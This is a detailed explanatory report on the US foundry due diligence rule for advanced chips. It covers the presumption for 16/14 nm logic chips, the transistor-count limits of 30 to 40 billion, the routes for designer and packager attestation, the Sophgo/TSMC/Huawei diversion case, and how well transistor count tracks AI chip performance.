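# The US foundry due diligence rule and its transistor-count limits for advanced chips

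## Why the rule was written: performance limits that foundries could not check

The foundry due diligence rule is a US regulation on the export of advanced computer chips. It determines which chips a factory may ship without a licence, and whose statements about those chips' capabilities the factory may rely on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released the rule on 15 January 2025, and factories had to comply from 31 January. Under the formal text, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS presumes that any logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) is a restricted AI chip if it comes from a manufacturing process of the 16/14 nanometre generation or newer, unless a source that BIS trusts attests otherwise.

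One way to overcome the presumption is an attestation that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for products without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI accelerators for data centres.

The rule uses transistor count as a stand-in for computing power, which BIS wants to keep from China. BIS considers computing power necessary for AI models that could help design weapons or speed up military decisions. It has restricted chips by their computing power since October 2022, but the factories making the chips often could not tell whether a design exceeded the limit. By late 2024 there was good evidence that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had obtained a large supply of Taiwanese-made AI chips despite a US ban.

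### From design file to finished package

Making an advanced chip usually involves three companies. A designer, such as Nvidia or Apple, designs the circuits and records them in a file. A foundry, which makes chips designed by others, builds those circuits on a silicon wafer by photolithography, etching and deposition. (BIS calls a foundry a "front-end fabricator".) Each wafer yields many dies, which are individual pieces of patterned silicon. A packaging company, known in the industry as an OSAT ("outsourced semiconductor assembly and test"), then assembles and tests the dies and encloses them in a package, which is the finished part. A package may hold one or more dies, with or without memory beside them.

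Some firms have more than one role. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, also packages chips, and BIS lists Intel as both an approved designer and an approved packaging company. A customer can also take bare dies from the foundry and hire another company to package them, so the foundry never handles the final product.

US export law reaches a factory in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rules. A chip made abroad can fall under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. TSMC's equipment contains US technology, which brings its Taiwanese operations under US export controls, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*. BIS thinks few chips above its performance limits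 fall outside these rules, because making one without US technology, software or tools is extremely hard.

BIS uses this reach in two ways, and the Huawei case involves both. First, it restricts chips by performance, so since October 2022 a chip above the limits has needed a licence to go to China, whoever the buyer is. Second, it restricts particular buyers through its Entity List of organisations it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. For some of them, including Huawei, the licence requirement extends to foreign-made goods that would otherwise be unrestricted. A chip below the performance limits could therefore generally go to an unlisted Chinese designer without a licence, but would need one to go to Huawei.

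### The performance test

The entry for the most capable AI chips on the US control list bears the number 3A090.a. A chip meets its limits in either of two cases:

- its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more; or
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

TPP combines the number of operations a chip can do each second with the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on:

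TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add a third. These operations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately. A chip with a datasheet figure of 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers therefore performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, and its TPP is 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, exactly at the limit. A chip rated at 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP.

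Further instructions prevent a designer from understating a chip's TPP. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. The TPPs of all the processing units on the chip are added together. Speed-ups from skipping zeros in the data do not count, however, because the formula uses the rate for dense matrices.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in modern processes. This second case covers chips that stay under 4,800 but are powerful for their size. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches the density limit if its logic dies cover about 270 square millimetres or less. At a TPP of 4,700, the threshold is about 794 square millimetres, so trimming a large chip's performance to just under 4,800 does not help its designer much. Below 4,800, the entry exempts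 chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

### What a foundry could and could not see

A foundry knows the manufacturing node and the area of every die it makes, so it can work out the denominator of performance density, at least for its own dies. The numerator depends on how many arithmetic units the designer has put on the die, what number formats they handle and how fast they run, and a foundry cannot simply read these off a wafer. It also cannot see whether the designer means to sell the chip for data centres.

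In practice, foundries relied on the specifications their customers gave them. They "faced substantial challenges" in detecting false ones, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. One of its two writers, Fang-Wei Lin, had been a lawyer at TSMC. TSMC makes the same point in its annual report for 2025, where it says export controls often depend on performance characteristics that foundries "may not be able to verify independently". In the equivalent passage of its report for 2024, TSMC mentioned only the difficulty of knowing where chips end up.

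TSMC has an interest in making this argument because BIS is investigating the company, but BIS reached much the same view. In the rule, BIS wrote that companies seeking to divert chips might misrepresent the chips' performance in ways that a foundry would struggle to check, and it gave several reasons.

BIS understood that a customer's contract with a foundry could forbid the foundry from analysing the chip's design file, which is confidential business information. A foundry with permission would still have found it difficult to work out the chip's performance from the file. Both problems remained even when the foundry kept the wafer through packaging and testing.

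The limits were even harder to check when another company packaged the dies. TPP adds up across processing units, so two dies with a TPP of 2,400 each would reach 4,800 in one package. A foundry could correctly conclude that each die was under the first limit and still have made the parts of a restricted product. BIS described a customer who orders a die with a transistor count just low enough to avoid attention, then hires a packaging company to build it into a product over the limit.

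BIS concluded that its controls would work better if they relied on facts that someone in the supply chain could verify. Two such facts were the node, which the foundry knows immediately, and the transistor count, which the foundry and the packaging company can establish together. Neither measures performance, and BIS kept the 3A090.a test as the legal definition of a restricted chip.

### Red Flag 19

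BIS had already tried a weaker form of transistor count. In October 2023 it tightened the performance limits after learning that some chips outside the original ones could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it had restricted. It also gave foundries new "red flags", which are warning signs that require an exporter to look into the end use, end user and destination before shipping. If doubts remain, the exporter should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

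Red Flag 19 concerned products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A foundry that received an order for one was to assume that it very likely needed a licence, whatever the customer had said about the technical parameters. This was sensible because it gave the foundry something to rely on besides the customer's word.

The flag's threshold of 50 billion transistors was too high. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could meet the 3A090 performance limits. The flag did not help foundries judge customers' claims about orders below the threshold, and a customer who knew the threshold could design a chip to stay below it. The memory condition was also hard to check. HBM is added during packaging, so a foundry selling bare dies would have had to rely on the customer's word about whether it planned to add HBM.

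Red Flag 19 also let foundries keep accepting their customers' classifications and shipping the chips, unless a red flag or something else gave them reason for suspicion. The 2025 rule reverses this default for every logic chip at 16/14 nanometres or below.

### Sophgo's orders and the Huawei processor

The House Select Committee on China (2026) says Huawei has been under a strict US export ban since 2020. The ban should have stopped TSMC from making chips to Huawei's designs, but Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, was not on the Entity List at the time and could still order chips from TSMC.

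Huawei then gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed the blueprints to TSMC, according to TechSpot's summary of a Reuters report citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The committee dates the resulting exports to 2023 and 2024 and calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei. It says Sophgo ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products, and that the dies left TSMC unpackaged, the situation in which a foundry knows least about the final product.

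Sophgo was openly Chinese. For its orders to look lawful, TSMC had to believe that the dies were for Sophgo and that they fell under the performance limits. The committee said in general terms that Chinese companies or their fronts could "simply lie" to chipmakers about both. What Sophgo told TSMC about this die's performance is not public.

The scheme came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC die in a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator made of several dies. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. That month TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip it had made for a customer might have ended up with a restricted entity or in its product. News of a Commerce Department investigation broke in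 mid-October, and TSMC responded that it was a law-abiding company with a robust export compliance system, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

The evidence that the processor contained a TSMC die is very strong, since it comes from a physical teardown and fits TSMC's own notice to the authorities. The number of dies Huawei received is much less certain. Lennart Heim, then tracking Chinese AI at the research institute RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching the design Sophgo ordered and thought they had probably gone to Huawei, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2025). PhoneArena's *Huawei’s chip workaround could cost Apple’s chipmaker over $1 billion* gives a lower number, "more than 2 million", but it is a consumer-technology article that also repeats the 3 million, so the lower number deserves little weight on its own. The House committee cites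 the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis for its figures of "millions" of dies and roughly $500 million worth of wafers.

The $500 million figure does not establish how many dies there were, since it is consistent with 3 million at about $170 each or 2 million at about $250. TSMC's annual reports do not give a number. A finished accelerator can contain more than one die, so the number of processors Huawei could build from them may be considerably smaller.

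### The response in January 2025

On 15 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the due diligence rule and a second rule that added 16 companies to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore. Sophgo Technologies Ltd. was among them. In its press release for both rules, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), BIS said these companies were acting "at the behest of Beijing" to advance China's goal of making advanced chips itself. The press release does not mention Huawei.

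The text of the due diligence rule does not name Huawei or Sophgo, and it mentions TSMC only as an approved packaging company. BIS described evasion in general terms. It wrote that it had observed "persistent efforts" to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and that the risk of a designer misrepresenting a chip and diverting it was "not hypothetical". BIS said it was also responding to companies that had repeatedly asked, in comments on its rules since 2022, for clearer guidance on how to confirm that a chip was under the limits.

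The link to Huawei therefore comes from other sources. CSIS presented the recent diversion of TSMC-made chips as the weakness that the rule addressed. The House committee went further, writing that BIS established the rule to close the loophole Huawei and Sophgo had exploited. The timing makes this very plausible, as does BIS's example of a die whose character changes when another company packages it. Whether a limit of 30 billion transistors would have caught the Huawei die depends on how one counts the transistors.

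### TSMC's possible penalty

A foundry can be liable if a customer's claims turn out to be false, even if it could not check them. TSMC warns its shareholders that it could be in violation of export rules if it exported a customer's product without authorisation and the product turned out to be controlled.

In April 2025 Reuters reported, again citing two unnamed sources, that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, which would be $1 billion based on SemiAnalysis's $500 million figure, so the reported sum looks to be at or near the statutory maximum.

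BIS sometimes does go that far. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment, for illegal shipments worth about $126 million. But in 2023 it settled with Seagate for $300 million, under 30% of the value of the more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives Seagate had shipped to Huawei. At that ratio, TSMC would pay closer to $140 million.

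The case still appears to be open. TSMC's annual report for 2025 mentions continuing cooperation with the authorities but no penalty, and the only material legal proceeding it lists is a patent dispute. In August 2026 Moolenaar still called the $1 billion a "potential" penalty, and neither TSMC nor BIS has announced a settlement since.

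## How the presumption works and how a foundry can rebut it

Since January 2025 foundries have had a fixed procedure for deciding when they may rely on a customer's claims about a chip's performance. BIS set it out in Note 1 to the 3A090.a entry on the control list. A company with an order to ship works through it roughly as follows:

1. Is the exporter a foundry or a packaging company? If not, the presumption does not apply.
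2. Is the product a logic chip made at the 16/14 nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors? If not, the presumption does not apply.
3. Has an approved or authorized designer attested that the chip's TPP and performance density keep it out of 3A090.a? If so, the exporter has rebutted the presumption.
4. Did the foundry package the die itself, outside China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and does it attest that the package is under the transistor limit? If so, the exporter has rebutted the presumption.
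5. Did an approved packaging company package the die, and does it attest that the package is under the transistor limit? If so, the exporter has rebutted the presumption.
6. Otherwise, the exporter must treat the chip as a 3A090.a chip meant for data centres.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 are alternatives, and one of them is enough. They correspond to paragraphs (a), (b) and (c) of the note.

### What sets off the presumption

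For a foundry or packaging company, only the manufacturing process determines whether the presumption applies to a logic chip. BIS takes its definition of the 16/14 nanometre node from a figure in the 2016 edition of an industry roadmap. Node names are partly marketing, but the separate test for non-planar transistors stops a foundry from taking a chip out of the rule by giving its process a larger node number.

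A foundry must presume that a 7 nm chip is a restricted AI chip whether it has 1 billion transistors or 100 billion. The transistor count matters only later, as one way to rebut the presumption, and the designer's word can still rebut it for a chip over the limit. The rule is therefore not a ban on chips with more than 30 billion transistors, though it is easy to misread it as one.

Because the procedure has no minimum transistor count, it covers many chips that nobody would use to train an AI model. For this reason, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry, asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It also asked for an exemption for the test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process. Under the January 2025 text, a foundry must presume that even these are AI chips if it sends them out for packaging.

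The presumption is that the chip meets the 3A090.a performance limits and that its designer intends it for data centres. Without the second part, a customer whose chip had a TPP just below 4,800 could avoid the 3A090.a control by telling the foundry that the chip was for gaming.

Nobody else in the supply chain has to make this presumption. A distributor exporting the same chip classifies it by its actual performance, as before. The presumption also doesn't cover computers and related equipment that have their own control-list entries. BIS therefore expected it to matter mainly when a foundry ships chips to a designer or a packaging company.

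A foundry that cannot rebut the presumption has to follow the licence rules for 3A090.a chips. In January 2025 those rules required a licence for every country, but that requirement was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026, so whether a foundry needs a licence now depends on the destination and on where the recipient is headquartered. BIS originally estimated that the due diligence rule would lead to 375 more licence applications a year. That is few for a presumption this broad, so BIS probably expected foundries to rebut it for most orders through one of the three routes.

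### Route (a): the designer attests to performance

A foundry can rebut the presumption with a datasheet or other attestation in which the designer states a TPP and performance density that keep the chip out of 3A090.a. Since 2025, such a statement has counted only if it comes from an approved or authorized designer.

Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted and named in the regulations. The list started with 33, most of them American, such as Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and Tesla. It also included MediaTek and Realtek from Taiwan, Sony from Japan and Infineon from Germany, as well as companies not widely known as chip designers, such as Boeing and the payments company Block.

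The interagency End-User Review Committee chose the first companies on the list. It considered factors including each company's compliance with export controls, ownership, history of buying advanced chips and ability to prevent diversion. BIS reasoned that companies with a strong compliance record were likely to be trustworthy. Foundries must still carry out technical checks on these customers, but a false datasheet would be as hard to spot as before, so this route depends heavily on the committee's vetting.

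A company that wants to join the list sends BIS a request for an advisory opinion. It must describe its ownership, its subsidiaries and any ties to governments or militaries, and list the advanced chips it expects to work on, with their performance and intended uses. It must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The committee then considers the company's record and the export controls of its home country. A refusal creates no new licence requirement, and the company can apply again. The government can suspend or revoke an approval.

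Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China, cannot join. BIS thought they might come under significant pressure to give foundries false information.

It is unclear how much the list has grown. In June 2025, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740*, showed no new names alphabetically between Advanced Micro Devices and Nvidia. BIS was still expecting to add designers in 2026.

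### Authorized designers and the December 2026 deadline

Many legitimate designers were not among the first 33, so BIS created a temporary status for the rest. There is no list of authorized designers. A company qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- its headquarters are in Taiwan or in a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, two US lists made up largely of allies and members of international export-control agreements;
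- it is not located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and its ultimate parent does not have its headquarters in one; and
- it has agreed to give the foundry the information that the foundry must report to BIS.

BIS expected companies from these places to be less likely to misstate a chip's specifications, because their governments share the US interest in preventing diversion. Designers in these places also provide the "vast majority" of foundries' revenue, and BIS wanted most of them to be able to carry on without a licence.

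The foundry must complete a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions for each authorized designer. Some are about whether the designer is a real company, such as whether it lacks a website or has a phone number with a different country code from its address. Others cover overlaps between its managers and organisations on US screening lists, parents or subsidiaries in China, orders too large for a company of its size, and payments above the market price. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag, and the foundry must investigate further before going ahead.

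The foundry includes this form in a quarterly report to BIS. For chips that meet the 3A090.a limits or fall under the presumption, the report also gives the designer, the product name and the number sold. Foundries do not have to report sales to approved designers. The first report was due on 31 May 2025. BIS put the duty on foundries because only a few companies can make such chips, while many more design them.

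The location test is weaker than the vetting for approved designers. A shell company in Taiwan with a hidden Chinese owner could pass it if the foundry did not discover the owner. The form makes this harder, and the reports give BIS a chance to notice what the foundry missed, but the company can place orders before any US official has reviewed it. That may be why BIS made the status temporary.

Under the original rule, a designer could have kept this status from 13 April 2026 only if it had applied to become an approved designer, and then only for 180 days. Less than a week before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. BIS said this would give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process their applications. It estimated that the extension would lead to 75 more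 requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers. As of early December, BIS does not appear to have moved the deadline again.

Under Note 1, the 180 days run from the date of the application, so early applicants can lose their status sooner. A designer that applies on 31 December 2026 keeps its status until 29 June 2027. One that applied on 1 July 2026 and is still waiting would lose its status as soon as the deadline passes, because its 180 days will have run out on 28 December. BIS may not have intended this, since its summary of the extension could be read as giving every applicant 180 days from the deadline. According to the summary, applications must also arrive by 31 December, but the note seems to let a designer apply later and be authorized from the date it applies.

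### Routes (b) and (c): the packager attests to the transistor count

If a chip's designer is not approved or authorized, the foundry needs evidence of the transistor count from whoever packages the chip. The count is the total for all the advanced logic dies in the package. It must be below 30 billion or, for packages without HBM, below the higher limits that apply from 2027.

Under route (b), the foundry itself packages the die and attests to the transistor count. The packaging site must be outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. BIS trusts the foundry here because a company that makes the dies and assembles the package knows what the final product contains and does not have to rely on the customer for the number of dies.

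Under route (c), an approved packaging company packages the chip and attests to its transistor count. BIS began with 24 such companies. They include the large specialists ASE and Amkor, chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and smaller firms such as HT Micron in Brazil. BIS looked for companies that already handled advanced logic chips and had headquarters outside Macau and the embargoed countries, then vetted them with other agencies. Packaging companies apply to join the list the same way designers do.

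The foundry and the packaging company can each establish the transistor count from their own work. The foundry can estimate how many transistors a die could hold without opening the customer's design file, and the packaging company knows how many dies are in the package and whether it also contains HBM. BIS accepted a less direct measure of AI capability because a customer would find it harder to fake. It judged that a product was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip if an approved packaging company had confirmed that it was under the limit.

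Route (c) is less reliable than this suggests because of its timing. SIA pointed out that the foundry needs the attestation before it ships the wafer, when the packaging company has not yet built anything. The packaging company can therefore attest only to the planned design, and even for that it needs technical details from the foundry. SIA wanted BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved packaging companies.

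SIA represents companies that would benefit from a lighter rule, but it is right about the sequence. In the Huawei case, the dies left TSMC unpackaged. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC could not have relied on Sophgo's account of the dies and would have needed an attestation from an approved packaging company, but that attestation might have rested on a plan from Sophgo. As a second check, the packaging company would see the real product when it assembled it, and would have to rebut the presumption itself before shipping the finished chips.

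Customers often share a wafer for prototypes to save money, and each receives a few hundred dies, usually unpackaged. The foundry knows each die's transistor count but cannot use route (b), because it has not done the packaging. SIA asked BIS to exempt these wafers or accept the foundry's attestation. If BIS wanted to keep some control, SIA suggested requiring an approved packaging company only above 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer on each production run. This seems reasonable, since a few hundred dies would make only a small AI cluster even if someone combined them.

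SIA also found gaps in the rules for packaging companies. The January 2025 text does not specify whether an approved company's subsidiaries are approved too, which matters for groups with plants in several countries. Route (c) also lacks route (b)'s condition on the packaging site, so it is unclear whether packaging at an approved company's plant in China qualifies. BIS allowed companies that only test chips to apply for approval, although SIA says they cannot verify a chip's transistor count. Approval would do little for these companies, because route (c) requires the approved company to package the chip.

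Paragraph (d) of the note, which forbids foundries to rely on a customer's word outside the three routes, appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it requires a foundry to presume that a chip is restricted if the final package has *fewer* than 30 billion transistors and no approved designer has attested to its performance. That would defeat routes (b) and (c). BIS applied the same sentence to packages "exceeding" the limit when it explained the rule, and that is surely what it meant.

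### Three orders

Suppose Apple, an approved designer, orders a 3 nm laptop processor with 60 billion transistors and a TPP of 600. The presumption applies because of the node. Apple sends the foundry a datasheet, and since a chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside 3A090.a at any density, the foundry has rebutted the presumption. Although the chip has twice the limit of 30 billion transistors, nobody needs to count them, and the foundry does not have to include the chip in a quarterly report. If Apple instead ordered a server chip with a TPP of 6,000, it could not truthfully give the attestation, and the foundry would have to follow the licence rules for AI chips.

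Suppose a small Taiwanese company that is not on the list and has no Chinese parent orders a 7 nm automotive chip with 8 billion transistors. Until the end of 2026 the company can be an authorized designer, so the foundry can accept its datasheet after completing the vetting form, and must report to BIS. If that status runs out before BIS approves the company, it can have the foundry or an approved packaging company package the chip and attest to the transistor count. If a Taiwanese designer in the same position had a 45-billion-transistor chip, the chip would be over the limit for both packaging routes, however low its performance, and the foundry could not rebut the presumption until BIS approved the designer.

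A designer in Malaysia, which is in neither of the favoured country groups, cannot be authorized. It can apply for approval, but its datasheet does not count while it waits. Under the January 2025 rule, it could still have a 20-billion-transistor chip made in Taiwan if the foundry or an approved company packaged it and attested to the count. A package with two of those dies would have 40 billion transistors, too many to qualify. In November 2026, BIS narrowed these packaging routes for some designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

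## How transistors are counted and what the count says about AI capability

A chip that has to use one of the two packaging routes must be under a transistor limit, which depends on the year of export and on whether the package contains HBM. Under Note 1, as the Bureau of Industry and Security reissued it in February 2025, the count must be:

- below 30 billion for any package, in any year;
- below 35 billion for a package without HBM, if the export is completed in 2027; or
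- below 40 billion for a package without HBM, if the export is completed in 2029 or later.

BIS set no higher limit for 2028, so under a literal reading of the note, the limit for packages without HBM returns to 30 billion transistors that year. A package with 33 billion transistors and no HBM would be over the limit in December 2026, under it in 2027, over it again in 2028 and under it from 2029. If its shipment slipped from December 2027 to January 2028, it would no longer qualify. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last until the 40 billion one replaced it, but a cautious foundry would have to plan for 30 billion in 2028.

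The other drafting fault is in paragraph (d), where BIS wrote "below" the limit but must have meant above it. Both faults remain. BIS reprinted the whole note in February 2025, but only to correct a row in the table of licence requirements. In April 2026 it changed only the designers' deadline. When BIS summarised its November 2026 amendments, it described fewer routes for some designers and no change to the limits. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) raised neither fault in its comments on the foundry provisions.

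The sentence that sets the limits is also easy to misread. SIA described the rule as aimed at chips that have more than 30 billion transistors and are packaged with HBM, but the 30 billion limit applies with or without HBM. The law firm WSGR reads the sentence as setting two requirements, the first being that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors or no HBM. On that reading, a package without HBM would meet the first requirement at any transistor count. But BIS's lettering puts the absence of HBM in a separate alternative that has its own transistor limit.

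### Counting by area or from the design file

BIS allows two ways to count the transistors on a die. The simpler one needs only the manufacturing process and the die's area:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

The foundry or packaging company then adds up the transistor counts of all the logic dies in the package made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. Memory stacks and logic dies from older planar processes don't count.

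BIS did not publish transistor densities, so the table uses common estimates for TSMC's processes. It shows the total logic die area at which a package reaches each limit.

| Process | Density (million transistors per mm²) | Area at 30 billion | Area at 35 billion | Area at 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 | 1,034 mm² | 1,207 mm² | 1,379 mm² |
| 7 nm | 91 | 330 mm² | 385 mm² | 440 mm² |
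| 5 nm | 138 | 217 mm² | 254 mm² | 290 mm² |
| 3 nm | 197 | 152 mm² | 178 mm² | 203 mm² |

A single 16 nm die can hardly reach 30 billion transistors. Lithography machines print a die in one exposure of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. At 16 nm, that area holds about 25 billion transistors. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip from 2017 made on a variant of TSMC's 16 nm process, came close to that size and had 21.1 billion. Cerebras exceeded that size by joining many exposures into a single chip almost as large as the wafer, but such designs are unusual. The 30-billion limit therefore matters at 16 nm mainly for packages with more than one die.

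A process's transistor density depends on the cell design, and a foundry usually offers several designs on the same process, some packed more tightly than others. BIS did not specify which to use, but it defined density as the number of transistors that "can be fabricated" per square millimetre, which suggests the tightest. Published estimates for TSMC's 5 nm process range from about 138 million to 171 million transistors per square millimetre, so the largest die that meets the 30 billion transistor limit could be 217 or 175 square millimetres, depending on the estimate used.

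Real chips are usually less dense than the process allows, because they contain wiring, input and output circuits and other structures that take up more room. Nvidia's A100, for example, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres of 7 nm silicon. Multiplying the maximum density of the process by that area gives 75 billion. BIS acknowledged that this method can give a number "significantly higher" than the true one. A die whose estimated count is under the limit will therefore almost certainly be under it on its true count too.

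In close cases, the foundry or packaging company can use standard design-verification tools to estimate the number of transistors from the design file. This is much easier than working out the chip's performance, but the customer's contract may forbid it.

This method also requires deciding what counts as a transistor. Designers fill gaps in a layout with "dummy" transistors, which do nothing in the finished circuit but help the factory etch and polish the wafer evenly. SIA said that BIS had given no guidance on these and asked it to exclude them from the count. BIS's instructions do refer to "both active and passive" transistors, which could well include dummies. Excluding dummies would help only designers who rely on the design file, because the area method doesn't depend on what is on the die.

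### Whether the limit would have caught the Huawei die

According to published measurements, the main die of Huawei's Ascend 910B is about 665 square millimetres. At 91 million transistors per square millimetre, it would have 61 billion transistors, about twice the 30 billion limit. A count from the design file would be lower. If the die were only as dense as the A100, it would have about 44 billion transistors, still well over the limit. The package also contains HBM, so the higher limits would not apply.

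The measurements come from a chip attributed to SMIC, China's largest foundry, and the version TSMC made for Sophgo may have been a different size. Huawei's original Ascend 910, which TSMC made in 2019, had a main die of only 456 square millimetres. A die that size would fail the area-based count, at 41 billion transistors, but at the A100's density it would have 29.9 billion and would just pass. The original package also held an input-output die made at 16 nm, whose transistors would have pushed the total over the limit.

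The rule would therefore very probably have stopped Sophgo's orders as placed, because TSMC could not have relied on Sophgo's word and the transistor count was too high. Huawei could still have gotten around the rule by using a front company in Taiwan that passed as an authorized designer, in which case nobody would have counted the transistors, or by ordering a smaller chip. The 910B is rated at roughly 320 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a TPP of about 5,100. If it has 44 billion transistors, a version cut down to just under 30 billion would have a TPP of about 3,500.

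### AI chips under the limit

BIS thought a package under the limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. One test of this is to shrink a known AI chip to 30 billion transistors and assume that its performance and area shrink in proportion:

TPP after shrinking = original TPP × 30 ÷ original transistor count in billions

Performance density stays the same, because TPP and area fall together.

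The A100 has a TPP of 4,992. If it were shrunk to 30 billion transistors, it would have a TPP of about 2,760 on 457 square millimetres, giving a performance density of 6.04. 3A090.a would still cover it, because its TPP would be above 1,600 and its density above 5.92. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. At 30 billion transistors, its TPP would be about 5,940, which is over the 4,800 limit that applies at any density.

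Chips do not shrink in exact proportion, because a smaller chip still needs memory controllers and links to other chips, so it may lose more than its share of arithmetic units. This matters for the A100 result because its density is only 2% above the threshold, and a small loss would take it out of 3A090.a. But Nvidia sells the A100 with only 108 of its 128 processor blocks switched on, and the transistors in the other blocks still count toward the total. A designer who got more of the blocks working would have some extra margin above the threshold.

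The H100 result is much stronger. The shrunken chip could lose another 19% of its performance and still reach a TPP of 4,800. Below 4,800, it would still fall under 3A090.a unless its TPP dropped below 1,600, because its performance density would be about three times the threshold. If the foundry had to count by area, the die could be only about 217 square millimetres, but the chip would still be restricted, with a TPP of around 4,200.

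Google's TPU v4, a real chip, also shows this without any scaling. It entered service in 2020 and has HBM and 22 billion transistors, 8 billion below the 30 billion limit. Google rates it at 275 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a TPP of 4,400, and gives its area as less than 600 square millimetres. Its performance density is therefore at least 7.3, which is enough to meet the 3A090.a limits. Google used 6,144 of these chips to train PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022. An estimate based on die area might put the transistor count well over 30 billion, but a count from the design file would show that the chip is under the limit.

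The makers' published figures show how loosely transistor count and TPP are related:

| Chip | Transistors (billion) | TPP | TPP per billion transistors | Meets 3A090.a performance limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 21.1 | 2,000 | 95 | No |
| Google TPU v4 | 22 | 4,400 | 200 | Yes |
| Nvidia L4 | 35.8 | 1,940 | 54 | Yes |
| Nvidia A100 | 54.2 | 4,992 | 92 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 15,832 | 198 | Yes |
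| Nvidia H20 | 80 | 2,368 | 30 | No |
| Apple M3 Max | 92 | under 1,600 | under 18 | No |
| Nvidia B200 | 208 | 36,000 | 173 | Yes |

The H100 and H20 are the clearest example of two chips with the same number of transistors but very different performance. Nvidia built the H20 for China from the same design as the H100 but limited its arithmetic performance, so the H100 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP).

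A chip with 30 billion transistors reaches a TPP of 4,800 if it gets 160 TPP from each billion transistors, and 1,600, where the density test begins, if it gets 53. Every AI chip in the table gets more than 53 TPP per billion transistors except the H20, which was deliberately limited, and three get more than 160. The V100 stays out of 3A090.a because its older process spreads its 2,000 TPP over 815 square millimetres, too large an area to meet the density test. The transistor limit is therefore fairly reliable for a single die at 16 nm and much less reliable for newer processes.

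BIS's "very unlikely" is probably right about ordinary orders, because most chips under 30 billion transistors are for phones, cars, networks and other everyday uses, and few are AI accelerators. But it is a poor guide to what a customer trying to evade the rule could design, and the rule is meant for those customers. The 30 billion limit and the 50 billion threshold in Red Flag 19 both have this weakness.

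SIA's proposed exemption for chips under 10 billion transistors has a smaller version of this problem. An H100 scaled down to 10 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 1,980 and would still meet the density test. SIA argued that such chips were unlikely to be used for AI training. This is reasonable, since a buyer would need eight of them to match one H100, even ignoring the overhead of connecting them.

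An AI chip under the transistor limit can still be restricted, because a low count removes only the foundry's presumption. A chip with 25 billion transistors and a TPP of 5,000, for example, is still a 3A090.a chip, and anyone who exports it to China needs a licence.

### Ordinary chips over the limit

SIA wrote in 2025 that there was a large gap between the rule's thresholds and typical commercial chips. That was true of most chips, but not of the best consumer products. Apple's M3 Max, a 2023 laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100, and the less powerful M3 Pro has 37 billion. The M3 Max's designers used its transistors for general-purpose cores, graphics and cache, and its TPP is well below 1,600.

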